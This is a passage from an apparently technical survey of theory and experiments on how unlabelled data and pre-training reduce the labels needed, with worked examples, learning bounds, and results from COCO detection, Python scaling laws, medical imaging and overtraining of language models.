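An error of 1% with 95% confidence then takes 185 labels instead of 300. The reduction approaches half as the required confidence rises. Ben-David and colleagues also proved that, for small ε, no learner can do much better.

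Their proof compares the number line to a strip of rubber. Stretching the strip can turn any smooth distribution into a uniform one, and a threshold remains a threshold. The density of the inputs therefore doesn't help locate the threshold. They conjectured that, for every family of classifiers, unlabelled data reduce the number of labelled examples needed by at most a constant factor.

The conjecture was too broad. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013), in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, showed that the saving can grow without limit for some very flexible families. But flexibility alone doesn't guarantee a saving. *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning* (2019) proves that there is none for the family of all possible classifiers. For classifiers that copy one of n yes-or-no inputs, the saving grows only with the logarithm of n.

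Larger gains usually come from assumptions about the labels, such as the cluster assumption of semi-supervised learning. Under one formal version of this assumption, Ben-David and colleagues showed that unlabelled data can reduce the number of labelled examples needed by at most a factor of d, the number of input dimensions, which could still be large for images. Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008) found in *Unlabeled Data* that unlabelled examples help when there are enough of them to reveal the clusters but too few labelled examples to do so.

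The assumption can also mislead. Suppose the inputs of each class form a bell curve of the same width, one centred at 0 and the other at 2. The best boundary is at 1, but the two curves overlap so much that inputs are most common there. A method that places the boundary where inputs are sparse will avoid that point. In another of Ben-David and colleagues' examples, where one class is more spread out, a boundary at the emptiest point between the classes gives about a quarter more errors than the best boundary.

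### Why the direction of cause matters

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) proposes a rule for when P(x) should contain information about P(y | x). It assumes that a cause is independent of the mechanism that turns it into its effect, so the mechanism stays the same when the distribution of the cause changes.

If the input causes the label, as when predicting house prices from features of the neighbourhood, P(x) describes the cause and P(y | x) describes the mechanism. Unlabelled data on more neighbourhoods then gives no information about how neighbourhoods affect prices, and Schölkopf and colleagues call semi-supervised learning "pointless" in this case.

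If the label causes the input, the situation is different. A person decides to write a 7, and that intention produces the image. The mechanism is now P(x | y), and the distribution of images is a mixture of what each digit produces:

P(x) = Σ_y P(x | y) P(y).

The classifier needs P(y | x) = P(x | y) P(y) / P(x), where P(x) is the sum of P(x | y) P(y) over the classes. Unlabelled images can therefore help, for example by showing the separate clusters in this mixture. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) cautions that semi-supervised learning is possible in principle when the label causes the input, but that this argument does not guarantee it works.

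Schölkopf and colleagues checked the rule against published results on 31 regression datasets. Unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven datasets where the target could be seen as a cause of some of the inputs (p = 0.0156). It usually helped little in the nine where the inputs caused the target (p = 0.65). This evidence is suggestive but weak, because 0.0156 is the smallest p-value a two-sided test of this kind can give with seven datasets, and the researchers decided the causal directions by judgement. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) reports the same pattern for language tasks, based on a decipherment experiment and a review of earlier studies.

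Recognising animals in photographs means inferring a cause, the animal, from its effect, the image, and this is the direction in which unlabelled data can help. But the argument is about unlabelled examples from the task itself. It extends to photographs of harbours only if the mechanism that produces them is partly the same as the one that produces photographs of elephants, such as the way a camera turns the outline of a solid object into an edge.

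### Five directions out of a hundred

A small example shows how much a good representation can reduce the need for labelled data. Suppose each input is a list of 100 numbers, each of which averages zero across inputs. The inputs have a variance of 1 along five directions and 0.25 along the other 95. The label is a weighted sum of the input's positions along those five directions, plus noise with a variance of 1. The learner has 20 labelled examples and a million unlabelled ones.

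With a million unlabelled inputs, PCA finds the five directions almost exactly. The learner then describes each labelled input by five coordinates and chooses five weights by least squares. Its *excess error* is the average squared difference, on new inputs, between its predictions and the best possible ones. If Z is the table of coordinates, with 20 rows and 5 columns, and e is the list of noise values, then least squares gets the weights wrong by

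(ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀe.

Averaged over the noise, the excess error is the sum of the diagonal entries of (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ times the noise variance σ². If the inputs follow a bell curve in every direction, averaging over them as well gives

σ² p / (n − p − 1) = 1 × 5 / (20 − 5 − 1) = 5/14 ≈ 0.36,

where p is the number of coordinates and n the number of labels.

With all 100 raw coordinates, the 20 labels give the learner 20 equations for 100 unknown weights. Infinitely many sets of weights fit the labels perfectly, noise included, so least squares has no unique answer. The learner would need another rule, such as a penalty on large weights, to choose among them. Least squares on the raw coordinates would need 381 labels to reduce the excess error to 0.36, since 100/(381 − 101) = 5/14. In this sense, the unlabelled data replaced 361 labels.

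The example depends on the weak variation in the other 95 directions. If the inputs lay exactly in a five-dimensional subspace, the 20 labelled inputs would be enough to identify it, and the unlabelled data would add nothing. With the weak variation, 20 inputs are too few to find the five directions reliably, but a million are plenty.

### When the representation discards what the task needs

Now suppose the label also depends on one of the 95 weak directions, with a weight of 2. This adds 2² × 0.25 = 1 to the variance of the label. PCA has discarded that direction, so no classifier that uses only the five coordinates can recover it. To the learner the missing part looks like extra noise, which doubles the noise variance, and the excess error becomes

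1 + 2 × 5 / (n − 6).

The second term shrinks as labels accumulate, but the first never does.

| Labels | Five coordinates, label depends on those five | Five coordinates, label also depends on a discarded direction | All 100 raw coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.36 | 1.71 | No unique fit |
| 196 | 0.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 381 | 0.01 | 1.03 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Beyond 196 labels the learner would do better without the pre-trained representation, which is negative transfer. Ben-David and colleagues proved a general version of this lower limit on the error. If a learner uses unlabelled data to rule out some classifiers, and none of the remaining ones comes within ε of the correct rule, its error stays at ε or more however many labels it has. In the example, PCA ruled out every classifier that uses the other 95 directions. The limit applies only to frozen features,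 since fine-tuning with enough labels could recover the lost direction.

The label has no obvious reason to depend on the directions in which inputs vary most. If its weights on the 100 directions were random and unrelated to the variances, the five main directions would account for only 5 / (5 + 95 × 0.25), or about 17%, of the predictable part of the label. So PCA helped in the first version of the example only because the label happened to depend on high-variance directions. Schölkopf and colleagues' independence principle is a reason to doubt that this will happen when the inputs cause the label.

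### Learning a representation from many labelled tasks

The earliest theorems about shared representations concern labelled source tasks. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, assumed that tasks come from an *environment*, a probability distribution over related tasks, such as recognising each character of an alphabet. The learner gets n labelled examples from each of t tasks and looks for one representation that suits them all. It then gets a new task from the same environment.

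Suppose the representation is a network with W weights that produces k features. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the factor 1/ε² for the required accuracy, the learner needs about

- W source tasks,
- k + W/t labels for each source task, and
- k labels for the new task.

If the representation has 10,000 weights and 50 features, a single task would need about 10,050 labels. With 100 tasks, each needs about 150, and with 10,000 tasks, about 51. The tasks share the labels needed to learn the representation, and a new task then needs only enough labels to fit its own 50 output weights.

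Baxter's guarantee covers the average error over tasks in the environment, so individual tasks can still have high error. If the best error achievable with the learned representation averages 5%, up to a tenth of tasks could have an error of 50% or more.

Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2012), in *Sparse coding for multitask and transfer learning*, used a dictionary in a different way from Raina and colleagues. Their dictionary describes the classifiers instead of the inputs: each task's weights are a sparse combination of K shared patterns. For a fixed dictionary, the average gap between a task's error on new data and on its n training examples is at most

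2Lα √(4λ(2 + ln K) / n).

Here L limits how fast the loss can change, α limits the sum of the absolute values of the code, and λ is the average variance of the training inputs along their most variable direction. The bound depends on the dictionary's size only through its logarithm, so going from 100 patterns to 10,000 raises it by just 30%. This suggests why a learner with few labels can still use a very large dictionary, as long as the codes are small.

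Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, added a condition on the source tasks. Write C(H) for the complexity of the possible representations and C(F) for that of the classifiers on top, which is roughly the number of parameters in each. If the t source tasks are diverse enough, the learner needs about

C(H) + t C(F)

labels for all of them together, and then about C(F) for a new task. The example with five directions shows why diversity matters. If every source task depends on the first direction alone, no amount of source data will teach the learner about the second, and a new task that depends on the second will hit an error floor.

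All three theorems assume labelled source tasks, which Ng's group wanted to avoid. Self-supervised learning partly avoids the need for labels, because predicting each hidden word in a text can serve as a small classification task.

### A bound for self-taught learning itself

Kumagai (2016), in *Learning Bound for Parameter Transfer Learning*, proved the first learning bound for self-taught learning with sparse coding. The theorem assumes that a single dictionary of patterns generates both the unlabelled and the labelled inputs. Each input is a combination of at most k of these patterns plus noise, and the non-zero weights are not too small. The patterns must be nearly at right angles to each other. The weights can follow different distributions in the source and the target, so images of elephants can combine the patterns differently from images of harbours. The theorem formalises Raina and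 colleagues' argument about shared edges.

Let Δ be the largest distance between a learned pattern and the true one. If Δ is small enough, then with high probability the classifier's extra error is at most

a/√n + bΔ + c n^¼ √Δ,

where n is the number of labels and a, b and c do not depend on it. The first term is the usual cost of having few labels, and the second comes from slightly wrong codes for new inputs. The third arises because wrong codes also distort the trained classifier. It grows with n because the theorem weakens the penalty on the classifier's weights as labels accumulate, which makes the classifier more sensitive to errors in its features.

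The third term stays below the first only if Δ is below roughly 1/n^1.5, which is 0.001 for 100 labels. If Δ shrinks as one over the square root of the number of unlabelled examples, a common statistical rate, 100 labels require about a million unlabelled examples and 200 labels require about eight million. These figures ignore the constants, but a target task with more labels requires a much more accurate dictionary.

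Real image patches do not meet the conditions. When a dictionary has 1,024 patterns for patches of 196 pixels, some pair of patterns must overlap by at least 0.064. At that overlap, the proof guarantees stable codes only for patches made of at most two patterns. Lee's example of a patch made of three edges exceeds this limit.

The theorem also doesn't bound the error of the best classifier that uses codes from the true dictionary. It only compares the learned classifier with that one, and both do badly if the codes lack information needed for the task.

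### Why predicting part of the input can help

Jason Lee and colleagues explained in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps* (2020) how predicting one part of an input from another can produce features for a task the model has never seen. They split each input into x₁, which the model sees, and x₂, which it predicts. Their key assumption is *conditional independence*, meaning that once the label is known, x₁ gives no further information about x₂.

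Suppose each text describes an elephant or a rhino in two sentences, and pre-training teaches a model to predict from the first sentence whether the second contains "trunk". The word appears in 60% of second sentences about elephants and 10% of those about rhinos. If p is the probability that the first sentence is about an elephant, the best prediction is

g = 0.6p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.5p.

The model was trained without labels, but p is a linear function of its prediction g, since p = 2g − 0.2. A prediction of 0.55, for example, means a 90% chance of an elephant. The labelled stage therefore has to learn only two numbers, a slope and a constant. With more classes, the number of labels needed depends on the number of classes instead of the size of the input, provided x₂ differs enough from class to class. If "trunk" were equally common in both kinds of text, g would be the same for every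 input, and pre-training on this word would not help.

Jason Lee and colleagues acknowledge that conditional independence rarely holds. Two sentences from the same page share a writer and a place as well as an animal, so the model's predictions reflect all three, and a linear probe may struggle to separate the animal from the rest. The paper also proves results for approximate independence, where the guarantee weakens as the two parts share more information unrelated to the label.

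### A general bound on unsupervised pre-training

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining*, wanted a theorem that didn't depend on one pre-training method. They assume that a hidden representation z connects the input to the label, so that x contains no information about y beyond what it reveals about z. Pre-training fits a model of x and z to N unlabelled examples, and the learner then fits a classifier to n labels. The excess error is at most about

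√(C_Φ/N) + √(C_Ψ/n),

where C_Φ is the complexity of the pre-training models and C_Ψ that of the classifiers. Learning everything from labels gives √(C_ΦΨ/n), where C_ΦΨ is the complexity of the two combined. Pre-training therefore moves the cost of the representation from scarce labels to plentiful unlabelled data.

This works only if the pre-training is *informative*, meaning that a model that gets the distribution of the inputs nearly right must also get the relation between x and z nearly right, up to changes that don't matter to the task, such as renumbering the clusters. Ge and colleagues give a case where pre-training is completely uninformative. Let x be pure random noise, equally variable in every direction, like television static, and let z be some fixed set of weighted sums of its entries. Unlabelled inputs then look the same whichever weights define z, so the weights can't be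 learned even from infinitely many inputs.

One application of the theorem is close to the example with five directions. In it, r hidden factors generate inputs with d dimensions and also determine the label. Up to constants, the excess error is at most

d/N + r/n, compared with d/n for ordinary regression.

With d = 100, r = 5, a million unlabelled examples and 20 labels, the first expression is 0.25 and the second is 5. These figures leave out the constants in the proof, which can be large. If the hidden factors and the label's weights have a size of 2, the proof multiplies d/N by at least 250,000, so the guarantee for a million unlabelled examples is no better than 25, which is useless.

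A second application assumes that inputs form clusters and that each cluster has one label. The theorem requires the cluster centres to be at least 100√(d ln K) standard deviations apart, where d is the number of dimensions and K is the number of clusters. For two clusters in 100 dimensions, that is more than 830 standard deviations.

In all of Ge and colleagues' results, the unlabelled and labelled inputs come from the same distribution. The theorem therefore covers semi-supervised learning, or pre-training on a collection so broad that it resembles the target, but not a case where the unlabelled images are ten landscapes and the labelled ones are elephants.

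### Recent theory

*On the Generalization Ability of Unsupervised Pretraining* (2024) is closer to current practice than earlier work because its bound allows fine-tuning, and it applies the bound to masked autoencoders. The bound depends on how well the representation transfers, how complex it is, how much the source and target tasks differ, and how well the model does at the pre-training task on new data.

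In *Features are Fate* (2025), Javan Tahir, Surya Ganguli and Grant Rotskoff proved that standard measures of distance between the source and target distributions do not in general predict whether transfer will work. In their simplified networks, success depended on how much of the target rule the pre-trained features could express. In the example with the discarded direction, the representation fails even though the unlabelled and labelled inputs have identical distributions.

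Also in 2025, Taj Jones-McCormick, Aukosh Jagannath and Subhabrata Sen studied the training process itself. They proved that, for a very simple network, starting from pre-trained weights can reduce the number of labelled examples needed by a factor that grows as a power of the input dimension, or exponentially in some special cases.

Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, proved that methods that train only part of a large model, or a small addition to it called an adapter, need fewer labelled target examples as the pre-trained model improves. *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (2026) makes this reduction a training goal by choosing features so that even the hardest source domain needs only a simple model on top, such as one with few non-zero weights.

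The number of features kept also matters. In the example with 20 labels, keeping ten coordinates instead of the five that the label depends on raises the excess error from 0.36 to 1.11. Keeping too few can drop coordinates the label depends on, which leaves an error floor that more labels cannot remove. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) analyses how many features to keep for linear probes in high dimensions.

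Computation may also limit how far unlabelled data can reduce the need for labels. *Relatively Smart II* (2026) raises the possibility that unlabelled data could greatly reduce the number of labels needed, but only for a learner much more complicated than one that minimises its training error.

### Conditions for transfer

These theorems differ in their details, but they share four conditions that researchers can test:

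1. The source and target have structure in common, such as Kumagai's dictionary. A simple test is to replace the source with one that lacks the structure, such as static, and see whether the benefit disappears.
2. The source is varied enough to reveal all the structure that the target uses. Researchers can keep the amount of source data fixed, widen its range, and measure results on new tasks.
3. The pre-training objective keeps what the task needs. If it doesn't, the error of a linear probe will level off above that of a model trained from scratch as labels accumulate. A network that had learned to ignore colour would show this on yellow and purple crocuses.
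4. Target labels are few compared with what learning from scratch would require. The benefit should shrink as labels are added, and a frozen representation may eventually do harm.

### Where the theorems fall short of real networks

Most of these results are upper bounds on error, and many are far too loose to predict anything. Even when a new task has a perfect representation, Baxter's theorem guarantees that training and true error are within 0.1 of each other only with more than 8,800 labels, however simple the classifier. Self-taught learning is meant for tasks with perhaps 20 labels. Comparing two upper bounds, as Ge and colleagues do, also doesn't prove that the method with the larger bound does worse.

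Counting parameters explains little about real networks. Lee and colleagues' Poisson codes with 600 patterns improved text classification with four labels, although a linear classifier on 600 features would need hundreds by parameter count. Bounds that depend on the size of the weights, such as the one by Maurer and colleagues, fit this result better.

The proofs also tend to assume that training finds the best possible model. Training a deep network may not find it, and the result depends on the starting weights, the order of the data and when training stops. Many of the theorems assume that the representation is frozen, whereas GPT and BERT were fine-tuned end to end.

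Some of the theorems' assumptions can't be checked. Nobody knows the true dictionary of natural images, or whether predicting web text is informative in Ge and colleagues' sense for a task nobody has thought of yet. The tests above can show afterwards that a representation kept what a task needed, but the theorems can't establish this from the unlabelled data alone.

Prompting is the largest gap in this theory. All of these bounds describe a learner that fits a classifier to n labels, and most become meaningless when n is zero. Yet GPT-3 could do some tasks well with no examples in the prompt.

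## How much pre-training saves over training from scratch

Theory suggests that pre-training helps most when labels are few, but the theoretical bounds are too loose to show how large the benefit is or when it disappears. Researchers measure the benefit by training the same network twice on the same labelled examples, once from pre-trained weights and once from random weights (the from-scratch baseline), and repeating the comparison with different numbers of labels.

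### What makes a baseline fair

A weak baseline makes pre-training look better than it is. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) showed how easily this happens in object detection, in which a network draws a box around each object in a photograph and names it. The paper trained networks on COCO, a set of 118,000 labelled photographs, and compared random starting weights with weights pre-trained on labelled ImageNet. It measured performance by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards boxes that match the ones people drew.

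| Training steps on COCO | From scratch | Pre-trained on labelled ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 |
| 360,000 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |

After 180,000 steps, a normal length for fine-tuning, the pre-trained network seems to be 3.5 points ahead of the one trained from scratch. After 540,000 steps the benefit has disappeared. The longer training is a fair comparison because the pre-trained network had already gone through 1.28 million ImageNet photographs about 100 times. Even with three times as many steps on COCO, the from-scratch network processed fewer than a tenth as many images in total, although COCO's images are larger and the two totals are similar in pixels.

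He and colleagues also had to change how the network normalises its internal values. The usual method works badly when only a few large photographs fit in memory at once. A pre-trained network can avoid the problem by reusing values from its earlier training, which a randomly initialised network doesn't have. Earlier researchers who overlooked this could easily have concluded that detectors need pre-training.

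Plotting accuracy against the number of labels, with one curve for the pre-trained network and one for the network trained from scratch, gives two measures of the benefit of pre-training. The vertical gap between the curves is the extra accuracy at a given number of labels. The horizontal gap is the number of extra labels the from-scratch network needs to reach the same accuracy.

### Effective data transferred

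Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, turned the horizontal gap into a standard measure. They pre-trained language models on ordinary text, without labels, and fine-tuned them on code in the programming language Python. Suppose a model fine-tuned on D_F characters of Python reaches a certain loss, and a model of the same size needs D_E characters to reach that loss from scratch. The *effective data transferred* is the difference:

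D_T = D_E − D_F.

For small fine-tuning sets, the measurements fitted a simple formula:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β,

where N is the number of parameters in the model. For models pre-trained on text, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. Take a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python:

D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 9.68 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters.

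Pre-training was therefore equivalent to about 475 times as much Python as the model received in fine-tuning. The figure for this case from Hernandez and colleagues' measured curves is about 1,000 times, so the formula is accurate only to within about a factor of two.

Because α is small, the benefit hardly grows as fine-tuning data increase. The next table gives the formula's results for the same model. For the second kind of pre-training, which used half text and half code in languages other than Python, k was 210,000 and α was 0.096.

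| Python characters for fine-tuning | D_T after pre-training on text | D_T after pre-training on text and other code |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 142 million (475 times) | 546 million (1,800 times) |
| 3 million | 215 million (72 times) | 680 million (230 times) |

With ten times as much Python data, D_T rises by about half, but the multiplier falls to less than a sixth of its previous value. Larger models gain more from pre-training, since ten times as many parameters raise D_T by a factor of 2.4. On a small dataset, a model trained from scratch soon stops improving as its size increases, while a pre-trained one keeps improving.

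The pre-training text may already have contained some Python, which could have explained how well the models did without fine-tuning. Their performance seemed to match that of a model trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to about 0.3% of the text, so Hernandez and colleagues added that much Python to the text. If stray Python had explained the performance, the addition should have doubled the effective data. The effective data rose 4.5-fold, so the original text must have contained much less than 0.3% Python, and most of the benefit came from other text.

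The formula also gives a rough answer for prompting, which the theorems could not cover. For a model the size of GPT-3 given a single character of Python, it estimates that pre-training on text is equivalent to 370 million characters of Python. Hernandez and colleagues call this speculative because it extends the formula to models about 100 times larger and datasets about 100,000 times smaller than the ones they used.

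The formula fails when fine-tuning data are plentiful. With more than about 100 million characters of Python, million-parameter models did better when trained from scratch. The pre-trained ones never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times the data that a from-scratch model could make use of. Hernandez and colleagues call this *ossification*, as if pre-training had made the weights too rigid to change. They had done little to optimize the fine-tuning settings, and better ones might have fixed the problem.

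### How many labelled photographs a detector needs

He and colleagues repeated their comparison with fewer COCO photographs. On these smaller sets, they chose training settings that suited the pre-trained network and used the same settings for the from-scratch network, which favours pre-training.

| Labelled photographs | From scratch | Pre-trained on labelled ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
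| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

The from-scratch network caught up somewhere between 3,500 and 10,000 photographs. With fewer, pre-training made a large difference. The pre-trained network with 1,000 photographs scored slightly higher than the from-scratch network with 3,500, so D_T was about 2,500 photographs, or 2.5 times the fine-tuning data. In the Python experiment, the ratio was in the hundreds. Even 2.5 may be too high, because when He and colleagues tuned the settings for the from-scratch network at 1,000 photographs, its score rose from 3.5 to 5.4.

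The number of photographs is a crude measure of training data, since some photographs contain many more labelled objects than others. On PASCAL VOC, another detection dataset, 15,000 photographs were not enough for the from-scratch network to match the pre-trained one, and it scored 77.6 against 82.7. VOC has only about 2.3 labelled objects per photograph, whereas COCO has about seven. The 15,000 VOC photographs therefore contain roughly 35,000 labelled objects, which is between the 25,000 or so in 3,500 COCO photographs and the 70,000 in 10,000. The two datasets agree quite well if the limit depends on the number of objects, though VOC also has fewer categories.

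Pre-training shortened training even when it did not reduce the number of labels needed. With 10,000 photographs, the pre-trained network reached its best score after 60,000 steps, while the network trained from scratch took 220,000.

### When pre-training makes a detector worse

Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training*, found a clearer case of negative transfer on COCO. They used a larger network than He and colleagues had used in most experiments, and made much larger changes to the scale and colour of the training photographs. On the full dataset, pre-training on labelled ImageNet raised the score by 0.3 points when these changes were mild but lowered it by 1 point when they were strongest. This is presumably because the altered photographs act as extra training data and reduce the need for pre-training.

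They also tried *self-training*, which uses the same ImageNet photographs without their labels:

1. Train a detector on the labelled COCO photographs.
2. Use it to draw boxes on the ImageNet photographs.
3. Train a new detector on both sets together.

| Labelled COCO photographs | From scratch | Pre-trained on labelled ImageNet | Self-training on unlabelled ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 30.7 | 33.3 | 34.1 |
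| 59,000 | 39.6 | 38.8 | 41.4 |
| 118,000 | 44.3 | 43.3 | 45.6 |

Here the from-scratch network overtook the pre-trained one between 24,000 and 59,000 photographs, several times as many as in He and colleagues' experiments. The catch-up point depends on the network, the training recipe and the task, so one paper's figure is not a reliable guide for another project.

Self-training helped at every size. Like self-taught learning, it uses unlabelled images that nobody chose for the target task, but it trains on the labelled task first, then trains further on that task with the unlabelled images. It takes more computation than fine-tuning, which was 1.3 to 8 times faster than training from scratch.

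Removing the labels from pre-training did not help. In a smaller network, pre-training with the contrastive method SimCLR scored 40.4, the same as pre-training on labelled ImageNet, while training from scratch scored 41.1. Zoph and colleagues suspect that pre-training discards information that detection needs. A network can learn to recognise an elephant without keeping track of where it is in the image, and contrastive learning also rewards features that stay the same when the crop moves. Results from Kaiming He and colleagues fit this explanation. When they counted a box as correct only if it matched closely, training from scratch beat pre-training by about a point.

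Pre-training on the same kind of task does not guarantee better results either. Zoph and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Shuai Shao and colleagues in which pre-training on Open Images, a large set of photographs with labelled boxes, also lowered scores on COCO.

In 2021 Yanghao Li and colleagues, including He, Girshick and Dollár, found that vision transformers pre-trained by masked prediction scored up to 4 points higher on COCO than ones pre-trained on labelled ImageNet or with earlier self-supervised methods. The lead grew with the size of the model. They described this as the first convincing gain from self-supervised methods on COCO. To fill in a hidden patch, a network has to represent what is in an image and where, so the result supports Zoph and colleagues' explanation. Newer models such as DINOv3 also have strong dense features, which fits that explanation, although they were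 mostly compared with other pre-trained models.

Detection is also an unusually well-labelled task. On a segmentation task with only 1,500 labelled photographs, Zoph and colleagues reached 41.5% without pre-training and 85.2% with the smaller of their two pre-trained networks.

### Medical images and speech

Hospitals often have few labelled images, so many medical projects start from networks pre-trained on labelled ImageNet. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) tested whether this helped models find diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs and five conditions in chest X-rays. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with the disease above a random one without it.

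With about 200,000 labelled retina images, the standard ResNet-50 network reached 96.4% when trained from scratch and 96.7% with pre-training. On the chest X-rays, pre-training helped with some conditions and hurt with others. Raghu and colleagues then cut the retina set to 5,000 images and included smaller networks of their own design.

| Network | Parameters | From scratch | Pre-trained on labelled ImageNet |
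|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 million | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| Smaller network T | 8.5 million | 93.6% | 93.9% |
| Smaller network W | 8.4 million | 93.6% | 93.7% |

Pre-training improves ResNet-50 by 2.4 points. But someone without pre-trained weights would do better to pick a smaller network, which reduces the gain from pre-training to 1 point. Although keeping the architecture fixed isolates the effect of the weights, it can exaggerate the practical benefit of pre-training, because an architecture designed for a million images is a poor choice for 5,000.

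Raghu and colleagues also found that meaningful reuse of ImageNet features was mostly confined to the lowest two layers, where the edge detectors are. In one small network, training on the medical task erased some of the edge detectors from ImageNet, and the same network did not develop them when trained from scratch. So the shared edges that Raina and colleagues relied on are not always useful, even for images. Random weights scaled to match the pre-trained weights in each layer were enough to speed up training a lot, so part of the benefit did not come from the features.

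Pre-training on unlabelled medical images may work better. In 2023 Shekoofeh Azizi and colleagues at Google pre-trained networks on labelled natural photographs and then on unlabelled medical images. On data from new clinical settings, these networks needed 1% to 33% of the labels to match a strong supervised model retrained on all of them. That model had also started from pre-trained weights, so the saving is in addition to any from ordinary transfer learning, and the experiment does not show how many labels a network trained from scratch would need to catch up.

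*How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) applies the measure of effective data to medicine, using six tasks based on recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The model family is called Transformer-SL. SL presumably stands for supervised learning, so this pre-training probably used labels. On three of the tasks, the exponent for fine-tuning data was between 1.78 and 2.59, compared with 0.18 for Python. With an exponent of 1.78, twice as many labels make D_T 3.4 times larger, so the multiplier rises with more labels. This cannot continue indefinitely if the from-scratch model eventually catches up. Smaller models also gained relatively more, the opposite of the Python result. Researchers therefore have to measure the exponents again for each field.

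Speech offers one of the best cases for pre-training without labels. Baevski and colleagues trained the wav2vec 2.0 network from scratch on all 960 hours of their transcribed speech. It got 2.1% of words wrong on clear recordings and 4.6% on harder ones, compared with 1.8% and 3.3% with pre-training. Pre-training still helped with 960 hours of transcripts, though the difference on clear speech was small.

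Network size can matter as much as the number of labels. In *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026), Muralidharan and colleagues shrank two image networks from a few million parameters to under 20,000. Below roughly 100,000 to 220,000 parameters, pre-training on ImageNet no longer reliably helped. A network that small probably has no room for both general features and the features its own task needs.

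### Better pre-training brings smaller gains

In *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) tested whether better pre-training helps more on new tasks. They used results from more than 4,800 image models, which had between ten million and ten billion parameters. The models had learned from labelled images in either JFT, a Google collection of 303 million, or ImageNet-21k, which has 14 million. In the main comparison, the researchers trained a linear probe on 25 labelled images per class of a new task.

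Accuracy on the new task rose with accuracy on the source task, but it levelled off well below 100%. Abnar and colleagues described the best models at each level with

e_target = k × e_source^α + e_IR,

where each e is an error rate and e_IR is the error that would remain if the source task were solved perfectly. Suppose k is 0.6, α is 2 and e_IR is 0.15. Cutting the source error from 50% to 40% lowers the target error from 30% to 24.6%. The next cut of the same size, to 30%, lowers it only to 20.4%, and no improvement on the source can take it below 15%.

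At least part of the remaining error came from the relation between source and target, because the error changed when the researchers switched the source dataset and usually fell when they used more target labels. Bad labels in the target task might explain the rest.

Performance levelled off early on two tasks that look little like ordinary photographs: classifying land use from aerial images, and classifying tissue in microscope slides of colorectal cancer. To see why, Abnar and colleagues trained classifiers on features from different layers. The last layer gave the best results on ImageNet itself, but the fifth or sixth layer worked better for the tissue slides. Larger models and more data mostly improve the detailed features near the top of the network, which help little with classifying tissue.

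Some choices improved the target while harming the source. When Abnar and colleagues increased the penalty on the weights of the final classification layer during pre-training, accuracy on JFT fell beyond a certain point, but several target tasks kept improving because the penalty pushed information into the lower layers, which those tasks use. The best penalty differed between targets. These experiments all used labelled sources and had no from-scratch baselines, so they measure what extra pre-training adds but don't show whether to pre-train at all.

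### Too much pre-training

With language models, extra pre-training can worsen performance after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, saved at different points in pre-training. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse on an instruction test than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% worse on a test of science questions. The 3-trillion version was roughly as good as one with half the pre-training. Springer and colleagues call this *catastrophic overtraining*.

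This is negative transfer only relative to a shorter pre-training. A model trained from scratch on the instructions alone would be hopeless.

Their explanation is that longer pre-training makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. They tested this by adding random noise to the weights of small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. At first, the gains from pre-training outweighed the extra damage, but eventually the damage grew faster.

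A simple two-layer linear network shows how this can happen. During pre-training it learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But the network stores the feature as a product of weights in its two layers, so noise in one layer is multiplied by the weight in the other. With noise of variance γ² on every weight and inputs of d numbers, this raises the loss by 2dγ²σ. The feature is worth learning only if

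σ > 2dγ².

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.5. A feature of strength 0.8 lowers the loss by 0.64 and adds 0.40 of noise damage, for a net gain. A feature of strength 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.09 but adds 0.15 of noise damage, so the loss would be lower without it. Fine-tuning changes weights in a more orderly way than noise does, but Springer and colleagues proved a similar result for fine-tuning when the new task differs enough from the old one.

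The effect did not appear in OLMo's 7-billion-parameter version at up to 3 trillion tokens. One possible explanation, still a guess, is that the effect depends on the number of tokens per parameter. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter, while the effect appeared in the smaller model at about 2,500. Meta's Llama-3-8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, had about 1,900.

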